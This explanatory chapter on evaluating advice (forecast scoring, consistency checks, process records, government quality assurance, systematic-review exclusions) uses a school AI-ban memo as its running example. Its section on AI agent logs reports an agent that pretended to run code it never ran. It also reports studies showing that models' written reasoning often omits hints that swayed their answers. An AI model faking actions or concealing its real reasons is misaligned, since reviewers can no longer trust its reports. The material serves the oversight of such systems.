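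A forecaster who can't talk to the other group, but expects its members to be competent and try hard, can best predict their median by honestly estimating the truth. The weakness is that any shared answer earns the prize. In Karger and colleagues' example, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if they all agree. If everyone lazily writes zero, nobody gains by changing their answer. Karger and colleagues reply that including one participant who is known to always work hard removes the incentive to be lazy, provided that people who work hard expect to reach the same answer.

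Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that they think the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues therefore suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If a district could recruit only six people per group, that chance would be 53%.

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. A second competed to match a panel of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, and a third knew that nobody would score its forecasts. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53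 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against actual outcomes, and both did better than no scoring. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse than scoring against outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61).

The second test used questions whose correct answers could never be known. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from Covid-19. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for the 2020 estimates. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other 7 said they sometimes had not.

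The close match shows reliability, but it is weak evidence of validity. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they could make the same mistakes. They also forecast total deaths, which could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their ranking of the policies could still be right, because an error in the total need not affect the differences between policies. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single measure, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues think this discrepancy may be partly due to how strictly each study defined an order.

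Reciprocal scoring can't penalise an error that both groups share. Suppose the ban would really raise writing scores by 1 point, but both groups rely on studies that overstate the effect by 4 points. Both medians come out near 5. Because payment depends only on the distance between the groups, everyone collects the full prize, even though the advice rests on an estimate that is about 4 points too high.

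### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Paying people to agree also gives someone with an unusual view a reason to hide it. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method that removes that incentive. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

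For a respondent who chooses answer k, the score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. The second term penalizes poor prediction. It sums over all possible answers j, and yⱼ is the share the respondent predicted for answer j. The term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and the positive number α sets its weight.

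Suppose the district asks its teachers whether they could enforce a ban in their own classrooms. Only 40% say yes, but the average prediction (the geometric mean) was 25%. The average prediction for "no" was 74%, and the actual share is 60%. The first part of the score is then

- ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47 for a teacher who said yes, and
- ln(0.60 / 0.74) = −0.21 for a teacher who said no.

A teacher who said yes and predicted a split of 20% to 80% also loses 0.10 for the inaccurate prediction. With α set to 1, that teacher's total is 0.37.

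This method rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own view as evidence about what others think. A teacher who could enforce the ban will expect somewhat more "yes" answers than other teachers do, and so more than the group predicts. That teacher should therefore expect an honest "yes" to score best. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

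The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have personally seen or concluded. Teachers may not fit that description, and few will understand the formula, so the district would be asking them to trust that it rewards honesty.

The method can also help when only a minority knows the right answer. If a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people will wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg will say no but expect many others to say yes. "No" may then be more common than predicted, even though most people said yes. But this works only if someone in the group knows the answer. If every teacher has read the same misleading article about chatbots, the truth serum will elicit honest answers that repeat the article's mistake.

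### Probabilities that cannot all be right

The superintendent can run one test of the adviser's judgment today, without waiting for results or recruiting anyone. The memo gives a 60% chance that the board will adopt the ban, and a 50% chance that, if it does, most teachers will be enforcing it by April. Suppose the memo's summary also says there is an even chance that the district will have an enforced ban by April. Writing A for adoption and B for enforcement, the three claims are

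P(A) = 0.6, P(B given A) = 0.5, and P(A and B) = 0.5.

They can't all hold, because P(A and B) must equal P(A) × P(B given A), which is 0.3. The adviser could lower the summary's figure to 30%, or raise the chance of enforcement after adoption to 83%. The arithmetic doesn't show which number is wrong, but the superintendent can now ask the adviser which one to change. The adviser may have written the summary as if the board had already voted yes.

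This is a real fault because an adviser willing to trade at these probabilities could be made to lose money whatever happens. A critic could sell the adviser, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the district has an enforced ban. The critic then spends 30 cents on a ticket from the adviser that pays 50 cents if the board votes yes. If it does, the critic uses those 50 cents to buy another ticket from the adviser, which pays $1 if the ban is enforced and so covers the $1 the critic would owe. The critic keeps 20 cents in every case.

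Researchers now use such tests on AI forecasters. Fluri and colleagues proposed the approach in 2023 and found that GPT-4 broke even simple rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended it to ten rules, including the one the adviser broke, and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite score 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% score almost 0.06. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but errors near certainty cost more in a bet.

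Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose answers were already known. Models that broke fewer rules generally had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, such as those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. These correlations are across whole forecasting systems, so they don't show that a particular consistent forecast is likely to be right. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to obey certain rules, this did not make them more accurate, or more consistent on the other rules.

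Newer models do better, but by how much depends on the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting systems commonly break elementary rules when they answer related questions separately. A model that can apply a rule may still break it when it has no access to its other answers. The adviser who wrote the summary weeks after the forecasts was in a similar position.

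Yuan and colleagues tested several ways to correct forecasts by GPT-5.1, a 2025 model that could search the news, on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026.

| Repair | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the reasoning behind related forecasts and revises them together | −9.3% | −82% to −90% |
| Average ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% to −53% |
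| Move the numbers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a model to reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction, but one gained little accuracy and the other lost some. The best method left a few contradictions. Without the reasoning, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This suggests that the superintendent should ask why the adviser's numbers conflict before asking for numbers that agree.

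An adviser can also easily make forecasts consistent without making them accurate. Suppose the adviser gives a 95% chance that a policy is adopted, a 90% chance that it is enforced if adopted, and an 85.5% chance of both. The third number is the product of the first two, as the rule requires, but all three may be far too high. A consistency check can therefore prove that at least one number is wrong, but passing it is very little evidence that the numbers are right.

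### From next spring to the next decade

A sceptic on the board could object that this tests the wrong skill. Predicting an April survey takes knowledge of local teachers, while the case for the ban depends on how children will write in 2032 and what software they will use. The evidence doesn't rule this out, because the Canadian forecasts reached only about a year ahead. Forecasts made more than six months ahead were no less accurate than the rest, but that is little evidence of accuracy over a decade.

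The Covid-19 forecasts show how quickly accuracy can fall. The teams' forecast for 2020, made with five months of the year left, was 26% too low. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. This is only one case, in an unusually volatile year. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock favour reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, but allow that the gains may be confined to the next one to five years. Paleka and colleagues hope that consistency will also indicate accuracy over longer periods. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so the result is not yet known.

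A good short-term record is still worth having, because an adviser who is badly overconfident about April is unlikely to be careful about 2032. It also helps to break the long-term claim into steps. The memo's argument is that chatbots replace practice, that less practice makes for weaker writing, and that the weakness lasts. If the first step is right, sixth-graders under the ban should be writing more without help by spring, which the district can check by counting their drafts. If they aren't, the argument fails, and the board doesn't have to wait until 2032 to find out. A positive result would still leave the later steps untested, the third of them for years. The adviser should say in the memo which steps can be checked by a given date and which the board would be taking on trust.

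## Keeping a record of how the work was done

Some parts of the memo can't be checked before the vote, but the superintendent can still look at how the adviser reached them. The finished memo shows little of this, because the adviser wrote it to present a conclusion and left out most of the work. A *process record* shows that work. It is a written account, made during the work, of the sources, steps, assumptions, choices and changes of mind behind a conclusion.

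### What to write down

A useful record starts with the question in the client's original words, since advisers often drift into answering a slightly different one. The adviser then notes each search, the main sources and how much weight each deserves, the assumptions, the points where the work could have gone another way, any change of mind, who checked what, and any remaining doubts. Dropped options and sources deserve their own list. A line or two per entry is enough, as in this extract from the adviser's record.

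| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 Nov | Question as the superintendent put it: "Should we ban student use of generative AI?" I asked which grades. All of them. |
| 3 Nov | My view before reading anything: ban through grade 12. About 70% sure for grades K–8, 55% for high school. |
| 4 Nov | Searched ERIC (education research database) for "generative AI" and "randomized", 2023 to now. 64 results, read 9 in full. |
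| 6 Nov | Trial with high school students: ordinary chatbot, tutor that gives hints, no AI. Heavy weight, because of random assignment and a final test without AI. Chatbot group did worse, tutor group about the same as no AI. No students below high school. |
| 9 Nov | Assumed the filter covers all 20,000 students at $4 each. Price from vendor's quotation. Haven't asked how many use school devices. |
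| 11 Nov | Had to choose a cut-off, grade 5 or grade 8. Chose 8, because a rule that changes partway through middle school would be hard to enforce. |
| 12 Nov | Changed my mind on high schools, from a ban to supervised use. Two principals told me teachers already set work that needs a chatbot. |
| 16 Nov | Finance office checked the cost sum. Nobody has checked my reading of the studies. |
| 17 Nov | Still in doubt: I found no study that followed children under 11 for more than a year. |

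The adviser favoured a ban for the younger grades a day before the first search. That doesn't prove bias, because an experienced adviser will usually have a first view and the evidence may support it. The adviser also dropped the high school ban after talking to principals, so new information could still change the recommendation. But the ban through grade 8 stayed the same even though the main trial was of older students, so a reviewer with limited time should check that part of the recommendation most closely.

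The fact-checker had found that the memo omitted the result for the hint-giving tutor, but couldn't tell whether the adviser had overlooked it. The entry for 6 November also shows that the adviser had seen the result, so the superintendent can ask why it isn't in the memo.

### Repeating a step and locating a disagreement

With the search terms and dates, a reviewer can repeat the search in ten minutes. If it now returns several new trials, the memo is out of date. If a slightly different term, such as "chatbot", returns twice as many trials, the adviser's search was too narrow. A reviewer couldn't detect either problem from the memo's list of references alone.

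Records are also useful when two analysts disagree. Suppose a second analyst puts the cost of the filter at $56,000 a year instead of $80,000. Their reports give only the totals, but their records show that both used the vendor's price of $4. The adviser multiplied it by 20,000 students and the second analyst by 14,000 school-owned devices. The district can resolve the disagreement by deciding which students the filter has to cover.

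Sometimes two analysts record that they read the same studies, gave them similar weight and expected similar effects, but one recommends a ban and the other doesn't. They probably disagree about how much lost practice matters compared with early familiarity with AI. The board can then stop paying for research and debate which matters more.

### Notes made at the time and accounts given later

A record written after the adviser finishes the memo is much less useful than one kept during the work. By then the adviser knows the conclusion, and can easily forget options that once looked attractive or remember a late reason as an early one.

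Much of the record of how work was done can disappear within a few months, as a failed rail competition in Britain shows. In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport announced that it intended to let a company called First run trains on the West Coast Main Line. In October it cancelled the competition after discovering serious errors. The Laidlaw Inquiry (2012), led by a member of the department's board, then tried to reconstruct what had happened.

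The errors concerned a loan that a bidder's parent company might have to promise in case the train operator ran short of money. The department had told bidders that it would set the amount by running each bid through a financial model containing 500 economic scenarios and raising the loan until the risk of default was acceptable. But officials had built the model for a different purpose, to design a way of sharing the risk of an economic downturn. They also failed to notice that its results left out inflation, so the loan figures were nearly 50% too low.

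On 27 June a committee departed from the published method and chose its own figures, a further £140 million for First and £40 million for its rival Virgin. The model's figure for Virgin was zero with the adjustments that the department's technical advisers had proposed. The inquiry interviewed all 14 people who had attended but could not establish how the committee had arrived at £140 million. They remembered different reasons and disagreed about whether the committee or its chair had made the decision. The draft minutes were short, the final minutes were even shorter, and nobody had taken minutes at an earlier meeting about the loans.

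Even a week's delay in writing a record led to a dispute. On 2 July an outside lawyer discussed the loans with the department's own lawyers, and about a week later wrote in a file note that they were clear the decision would not be revisited. The department's lawyers disputed that part of the note. Nobody contested the wording of emails sent on 2 July itself, which the inquiry could simply quote.

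Saved drafts also helped the inquiry, which could spot a change in wording because both versions of a paper survived. The version for a meeting on 25 July said that First's loan "reflects the view taken by the Department following the risk adjustments". The version for a more senior committee dropped the words "the view taken by the Department following", which made the figure look like the direct result of a calculation.

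The cancellation cost taxpayers at least £8.9 million in staff, legal and adviser costs, according to figures in the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the Intercity West Coast franchise competition*. Better notes alone would not have prevented the cancellation. The outside lawyer raised the problem within days of the committee's decision, but apparently nobody formally reported it to senior officials. The Laidlaw Inquiry also blamed a rushed timetable, overstretched staff and confused responsibilities.

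### The AQuA Book

After the cancellation, the government asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments checked their analytical models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that a single senior person be responsible for each important model throughout its life, and that staff document a model as they develop it. The review led to the AQuA (Analytical Quality Assurance) Book, official guidance first published in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), applies to every kind of government analysis, including work that uses AI.

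The guidance divides responsibility among four roles. The *commissioner* asks for the analysis and explains its purpose. The *analyst* designs it, carries it out and makes the first checks. The *assurer* reviews those checks, adds others where necessary and reports errors. The *approver* examines the work of both and signs it off. On a small job one person may fill several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. For the memo, the superintendent could be both commissioner and approver, with the adviser as analyst and someone from the district's research office as assurer.

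The analyst keeps three logs, for assumptions, decisions and data. Each entry in the assumptions log should include the assumption's likely effect and reliability, who made it, when and why, and who approved it. The adviser's entry for 9 November is incomplete. It should also include how much the cost and the filter's coverage would fall if fewer students use school devices than assumed, and it should rate the assumption as unreliable, because the adviser never asked how many students use them.

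The AQuA Book also distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether the analysis meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether it suits its intended use. Even if the rail model had worked perfectly for designing the risk-sharing scheme, it still needed validation for setting the size of a loan. The National Audit Office found that the model received no extra checks when the department began using it for this new purpose.

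All analysis must have some formal checking by an independent person, but the amount should be proportionate to the complexity of the work and to the likelihood and consequences of an error. Extra checks mainly make errors less likely, since analysts can rarely change the consequences. Analysis needs more checking when it uses a new method or is the only basis for a decision. The assurer would therefore spend little time on the price of the filter, which hardly affects the decision, and much more on whether the results of a trial of high school students apply to sixth-graders. If there isn't time for every check, the analyst should deal with the greatest risks first and tell the commissioner what remains unchecked.

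Evidence on how well this system works is limited. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) looked at 12 cases in four departments, nine years after Macpherson's review. A government working group had found progress in every department, but some of the models in these cases had no assurance plan or no record of checks. The person checking a model usually sat in the same team as the person who built it. In a separate audit of one department's accounts, the office found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. These findings show that departments often didn't follow the guidance, but without a comparison group the office couldn't tell how many errors departments avoid when they do follow it. Checks can also miss errors, as they did when England's Department for Education miscalculated school funding for 2024–25.

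### What an AI agent's log contains

If the adviser uses an AI agent for the research, software can keep much of the record automatically. A full log contains the prompts, every *tool call* (a request by the agent to search, open a page or run code), the results, and any reasoning the agent wrote. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) used such logs in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* to check whether research agents followed a recommended procedure. One task was to add up the points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a particular race.

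An agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini never looked up the race calendar, picked the wrong race, and then pretended to run code to do the addition. A reader who saw only its messages might have believed that the code had run, but a reviewer with the full log could see that there was no tool call. Gritta and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have the whole log, including the parts that the user never sees.

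That can be a lot to read. On the same task, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini accumulated about 750,000 tokens, roughly half a million words. It followed 97% of the procedure, weighted by importance, but got the answer wrong.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the real reason

A reviewer should trust the agent's written reasoning less than any other part of the log, even though it looks the most informative because it seems to explain the agent's actions. The reasoning may leave out whatever actually determined the answer, a failing researchers call *unfaithfulness*.

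In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is candid.

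Another test from the same year gave much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models gave the same answer to both and produced a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

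The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because the studies counted different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a planted hint seemed to have changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs and could detect only reasoning that led to a contradiction. Neither figure is an estimate for policy memos, and newer models have replaced the ones in both studies.

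It also matters whether the reviewer has the model's raw reasoning, the provider's summary of it, or an explanation written for the user. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns against treating these as interchangeable. A summary can omit a step from the original.

A district can run its own version of the hint test. Suppose the adviser's prompt to the agent mentioned that the superintendent leans towards a ban. The adviser can run the task ten more times with that sentence and ten times without it. If the agent recommends a ban nine times with the sentence and three times without it, the superintendent's preference is influencing the advice, whatever reasons the agent gives. The adviser's own notes may be unreliable in the same way. The adviser may have sincerely written that grade 8 was easier to enforce, even though the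 superintendent's known opinion influenced the decision more.

### Steps that never reach the reviewer

A complete and accurate log can still mislead a reviewer whose copy is missing the important steps. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, describe how this happened in their own research. They wanted to know whether an AI judge is more likely to recognise a wrong step if it can also read what happened afterwards. From each of 30 logs of AI agents at work, they took one wrong step and one correct step. The judge saw each step twice, once in a log that stopped at that step and once in the full log.

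Software converted the logs into plain text for the judge. It copied the agents' messages but left out every tool call. Many steps consisted only of tool calls, so 53 of the 60 steps appeared blank. The researchers later restored the calls and repeated the test. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the number of steps marked as errors changed as follows (out of 30 in each row).

| What the judge read | Tool calls missing | Tool calls restored |
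|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, log stops there | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong step, full log | 17 | 22 |
| Correct step, log stops there | 0 | 2 |
| Correct step, full log | 2 | 2 |

The researchers measured the benefit of the full log as the increase in error marks on wrong steps minus the increase on correct ones. This was (17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13 with the calls missing and (22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2 with them restored. Most of the apparent benefit came from the copying fault, because the judge usually declined to decide when the log stopped at a blank step, and the researchers counted that as finding no error.

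The pipeline's safeguards missed the fault. Each text file matched its *hash*, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, but a hash can't show that the file's original contents were right. Two separately written checking programs also passed the files. The judges' verdicts didn't reveal the fault either. Four other AI judges marked many of the blank steps as errors, including between 7 and 22 of the 27 blank steps that were correct.

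Xia and colleagues call evidence that a judge received what it needed *input assurance*, and propose four tests for it:

1. Convert a step whose action is stored only as a tool call, and check that the action appears in the judge's copy.
2. Break each rule on purpose, and see whether the checking program notices.
3. Make a check fail, and confirm that the faulty file goes no further.
4. Alter a file after its last check, and confirm that the judge never reads it.

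With three added controls, the researchers stopped 18 of 19 deliberate faults, and the other was harmless. But they built the controls for this pipeline and knew its code when they wrote the faults. They also chose the pipeline because they had already found the missing calls, so the study gives no estimate of how common such faults are.

People can be in the same position as the AI judge. The senior officials who approved the rail contract read papers that left out how the committee had set the loan. A principal reviewing an AI-assisted memo may receive a ten-page summary of a log that would fill a bookshelf. The first of the four tests works here too. The adviser picks three steps that mattered, such as the decision to set aside the tutoring result, and checks that the summary includes each one.

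### What records cost

Keeping a record takes time, and so does checking it. Many of the people HM Treasury consulted for Macpherson's review thought lack of time was the biggest obstacle to good quality assurance. The nine entries in the extract might take the adviser an hour, which is little time for a decision that affects 20,000 students. Noting every article skimmed and every sentence rewritten could take longer than writing the memo itself, and would make the one entry that matters hard to find.

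Records can also make people too cautious. An adviser who expects a hostile board member to read the notes has a reason to leave out the early hunch, the change of mind and the remaining doubts, which are the most useful entries. The superintendent can reduce this pressure by treating a recorded change of mind as a sign of careful work and by keeping the notes out of the adviser's performance review. The Treasury's review describes one department where modellers met regularly, each bringing an example of an error and explaining what had gone wrong. But a public body can't promise complete privacy, because a court or a freedom of information request may force it to release the notes.

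Some records exist mainly for show. One of the rail papers named a sponsor who told the Laidlaw Inquiry that they had no role in the paper. A check can also become meaningless by accident. One program in Xia and colleagues' study computed a file's hash twice from the same text and compared the results, so the check could never fail.

A reviewer who suspects that the record was made up afterward can check whether every entry supports the final recommendation, nobody changes their mind, and the file's history shows that the adviser wrote it all in one afternoon. It is simpler to make the record hard to fake. If the adviser emails each week's entries to the superintendent's office, a later rewrite won't match the copies there.

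## Recording what was left out and why

The adviser's record mentions several things that never reached the memo, such as a ban ending at grade 5 and the trial's result for the hint-giving tutor, but they are scattered among dated entries. They should be listed separately, because omissions are the errors a reader is least able to see. Anyone can check a wrong figure that is on the page, but a board member would notice a missing option only by thinking of it independently, and someone who could do that reliably would have less need of an adviser.

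A *documented exclusion* is an option, source, hypothesis or method that someone considered and dropped, listed with the reason. Giving the reason lets other people dispute the choice. The adviser rejected grade 5 as the cut-off because "a rule that changes partway through middle school would be hard to enforce". If the district's middle schools start at grade 6, that reason is wrong, because a ban through grade 5 would end when students changed schools. Any principal who read the reason could quickly have corrected the adviser, but the memo doesn't mention that grade 5 was considered.

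### How medical reviewers list what they drop

Medical researchers have developed this practice furthest, in *systematic reviews*, which gather and weigh the studies on one question using explicitly stated methods. Many follow a reporting guideline called PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses). *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) explains the guideline's 27 items and distinguishes a *record* (a title or abstract in a database) from a *report* (a document) and a *study* (the investigation itself). One trial may produce several reports, and a reviewer who mistook them for separate studies would count the same patients twice.

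The reviewers then show how they got from the first search to the final set. In one of the guideline's examples, they found 1,333 records, removed 241 duplicates, excluded 1,058 of the remaining 1,092 at screening, and excluded 28 of the 34 documents they read in full, which left six papers.

Reviewers should report these numbers under item 16a of the guideline, with the main reasons for rejecting documents at the last stage. Under item 16b, they should also cite the studies that might appear to qualify but which they excluded, and explain each decision. They don't have to account for each of the 1,058 records. Page and colleagues want any contentious exclusions stated clearly in the report. They also suggest listing studies that looked relevant but whose full text the reviewers couldn't get.

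The PRISMA 2020 example for item 16b comes from a review of drug-coated balloons for reopening arteries that have narrowed again inside a stent. The reviewers named seven excluded studies. They dropped one because its patients' arteries had narrowed outside a stent, and another because it compared new patients with a historical group. A cardiologist who thinks a historical comparison is good enough can look up that study and see whether it would change the result.

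A second tool, AMSTAR 2, is for judging a finished review. For item 7, the appraiser checks whether the reviewers listed the excluded studies and justified the exclusions. On the AMSTAR scoring form, a list of the potentially relevant studies that the reviewers read in full and excluded earns a "partial yes", and a full "yes" also requires the reasons. De Santis, Pieper and colleagues (2023) explain in *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews* that the tool's developers count item 7 among seven critical items out of 16. One critical flaw reduces confidence in a review to "low", and two reduce it to "critically low".

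Some users think this is too harsh. De Santis and colleagues cite an appraisal that rated most of 81 heart-failure reviews "critically low", even though high-impact journals had published them. The appraisers questioned whether a missing protocol and a missing list should lower a rating that far. They have a point, because a missing list isn't evidence that the reviewers chose badly, though it does prevent readers from checking whether they did.

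### How many reviewers comply

Many reviewers don't list the studies they excluded. Kitsiou, Paré and Jaana (2013), in *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions*, checked 24 reviews of systems that send patients' readings, such as blood pressure, from home to a clinic. Only 25% listed the excluded studies, although 63% gave adequate reasons for exclusion. If a review gives reasons but no list, a reader might learn that the reviewers dropped eight studies for lack of a control group, but not which eight. None of the 14 reviews in *An overview of systematic reviews of economic evaluations*, which covers public health programmes run from pharmacies, provided a list of excluded studies with reasons. Nor did any of the 27 reviews in *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, a 2026 appraisal.

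Two larger counts seem to contradict each other. Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues (2024), in *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist*, found that only 7 of 67 reviews (10%) met the item on excluded studies, though all 67 reported using PRISMA 2020. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance of systematic reviews and meta-analyses in ophthalmology with the PRISMA statement*, credited 196 of 207 reviews (95%) with meeting the same item.

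The samples differ, since Lee and colleagues looked only at 11 leading eye journals, and so do the standards. Ivaldi and colleagues required every element that the guideline calls essential, while Lee and colleagues also gave credit for an equivalent description or a reasonable explanation of why something was missing. A diagram with the number of studies dropped for each reason would fail Ivaldi and colleagues' standard but might meet Lee and colleagues'. *The Effectiveness of eHealth Interventions for Weight Loss and Weight Loss Maintenance* explicitly made a similar allowance. It did not treat a missing list of excluded studies as a critical flaw, because most of the reviews it appraised gave such numbers and so had probably documented the reasons. That may well be true, but a reader can't dispute a number without knowing which studies it covers.

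These counts don't test whether reviews with a list have sounder conclusions. The better argument for lists is a case where researchers used them to settle a disagreement.

### Two reviews of the same question

In March 2014, two teams published systematic reviews, a week apart, of programmes to protect children from tobacco smoke. Ruchi Baxi's team, working for Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of health research, included 57 studies. Laura Rosen's team included 30. Of the 61 studies covered in total, only 26 appeared in both reviews.

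Rosen and Suhami (2016), in *The art and science of study identification*, traced why each of the 35 studies was missing from the other review. Rosen had led the smaller review and Suhami had run its search, so they were not neutral. But they published a reason for every study, so others can check their account.

| Why one review lacked the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| It was outside the review's scope (for example, the children were too old) | 9 |
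| It had not measured the outcomes the review needed | 8 |
| Its authors had reported too little data | 6 |
| A search filter, index term or keyword missed it | 3 |
| The reviewers had not searched PubMed, which has the newest papers | 2 |
| Its stated topic was too general for the search to find it | 2 |
| The two teams applied the same rule differently | 2 |
| The reasons were mixed or unclear | 3 |

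The first three rows account for 23 of the 35, and they mostly follow from what each team set out to do. Rosen's team combined the studies' results statistically, so it couldn't use a study that didn't report its averages or sample sizes. Baxi's team could include such a study because it summarised the findings in words.

When a team states why it excluded a study, a third reader can check the paper and decide whether they agree. The two teams applied the same rule differently to two studies. Baxi's team excluded one because reducing children's exposure to smoke wasn't among its primary objectives, but Rosen and Suhami found that goal stated in the paper's introduction. Rosen's team excluded the other, a trial that compared two active programmes, because it was unclear which of them should count as the control group. Baxi's team accepted that trial under the same rule about study design.

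The reviews also reached different conclusions. Baxi's team reported that only 14 of 57 studies found a statistically significant reduction in children's exposure, and concluded that nobody had clearly shown the programmes to work. Rosen's team found them "moderately beneficial". A reader who knew only that one review included nearly twice as many studies as the other might attribute the disagreement to the choice of studies.

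Rosen and Suhami checked whether the selection of studies explained the reviews' different results. Adding all four of the studies that Baxi's team lacked would have changed its count from 14 of 57 to 16 of 61, or from 25% to 26%. At most one of the studies that Rosen's search had missed could have qualified, and adding it moved the main estimate of benefit, a relative risk, from 1.12 to 1.13. They didn't rerun the smaller review with every study it had deliberately excluded, because many lacked the necessary data, so they couldn't rule out some effect of scope. The results more likely differed because one team counted significant results and the other pooled results.

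Those methods can disagree even on identical studies. Suppose ten studies each find a benefit of 1 point with a standard error of 0.7. The ratio of benefit to standard error is 1 / 0.7 = 1.4, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so a reviewer who counts significant results finds none. A reviewer who pools the studies gets a standard error of 0.7 / √10 = 0.22 and a ratio of about 4.5, which is strong evidence of a benefit.

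When a review doesn't state why it left studies out, readers may be unable to work out the reasons. In *How explicable are differences between reviews*, Woodman, Thomas and Dickson (2012) compared eight reviews of community programmes to promote physical activity and found that 22 of the 28 studies appeared in only one review. They had to guess why the other reviews lacked these studies, using each review's stated scope and the studies' abstracts. They could explain every absence from the three reviews that met their standard for being systematic, but could find no reason for 12 absences from one of the other reviews and seven from another.

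### Estimating what both searches missed

A list of exclusions leaves out anything the search missed. Rosen's search, for instance, used a filter for controlled trials. The filter removed a study with randomly assigned participants because the database hadn't indexed it as a randomised trial, so it never reached the list of rejected studies. An adviser should therefore record search terms and filters along with the exclusions.

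If two people search independently, the overlap between their results gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Ecologists use this method, *capture–recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If the first catch has n₁ fish, the second has n₂, and m are in both, the estimated population is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

For the two smoking reviews, this gives 57 × 30 / 26 ≈ 66 studies. The teams had 61 between them, so about five seem to be missing.

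But the method assumes that both teams were looking for the same set of studies and that every study was equally easy to find. The first assumption fails because Baxi's team accepted studies that Rosen's rules excluded. When Rosen's team found a study and rejected it, the formula counts that study as one the team missed.

The exclusion reasons allow a fairer count that includes the studies each team found but excluded. Of the 61 studies, Baxi's team found 58, Rosen's team 49, and both teams 46. The estimated total becomes 58 × 49 / 46 ≈ 62, which leaves only about one study that neither team found. So most of the apparent shortfall came from the eligibility rules.

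Even this figure is only illustrative. It leaves out studies that both teams found and rejected, and Rosen and Suhami couldn't establish whether Baxi's team had seen one of the 61. Both teams also searched several of the same databases, so a paper that was hard for one to find was probably hard for the other too, which makes the estimate too low.

The district could apply the same method to its options. Suppose two people separately list possible AI policies, one naming 12 and the other 10, with eight in common. Together they have named 14, and the formula gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. But if both are former principals, they will tend to miss the same policies, so the superintendent would learn more by asking a parent or a librarian for the second list.

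### Options that governments consider and drop

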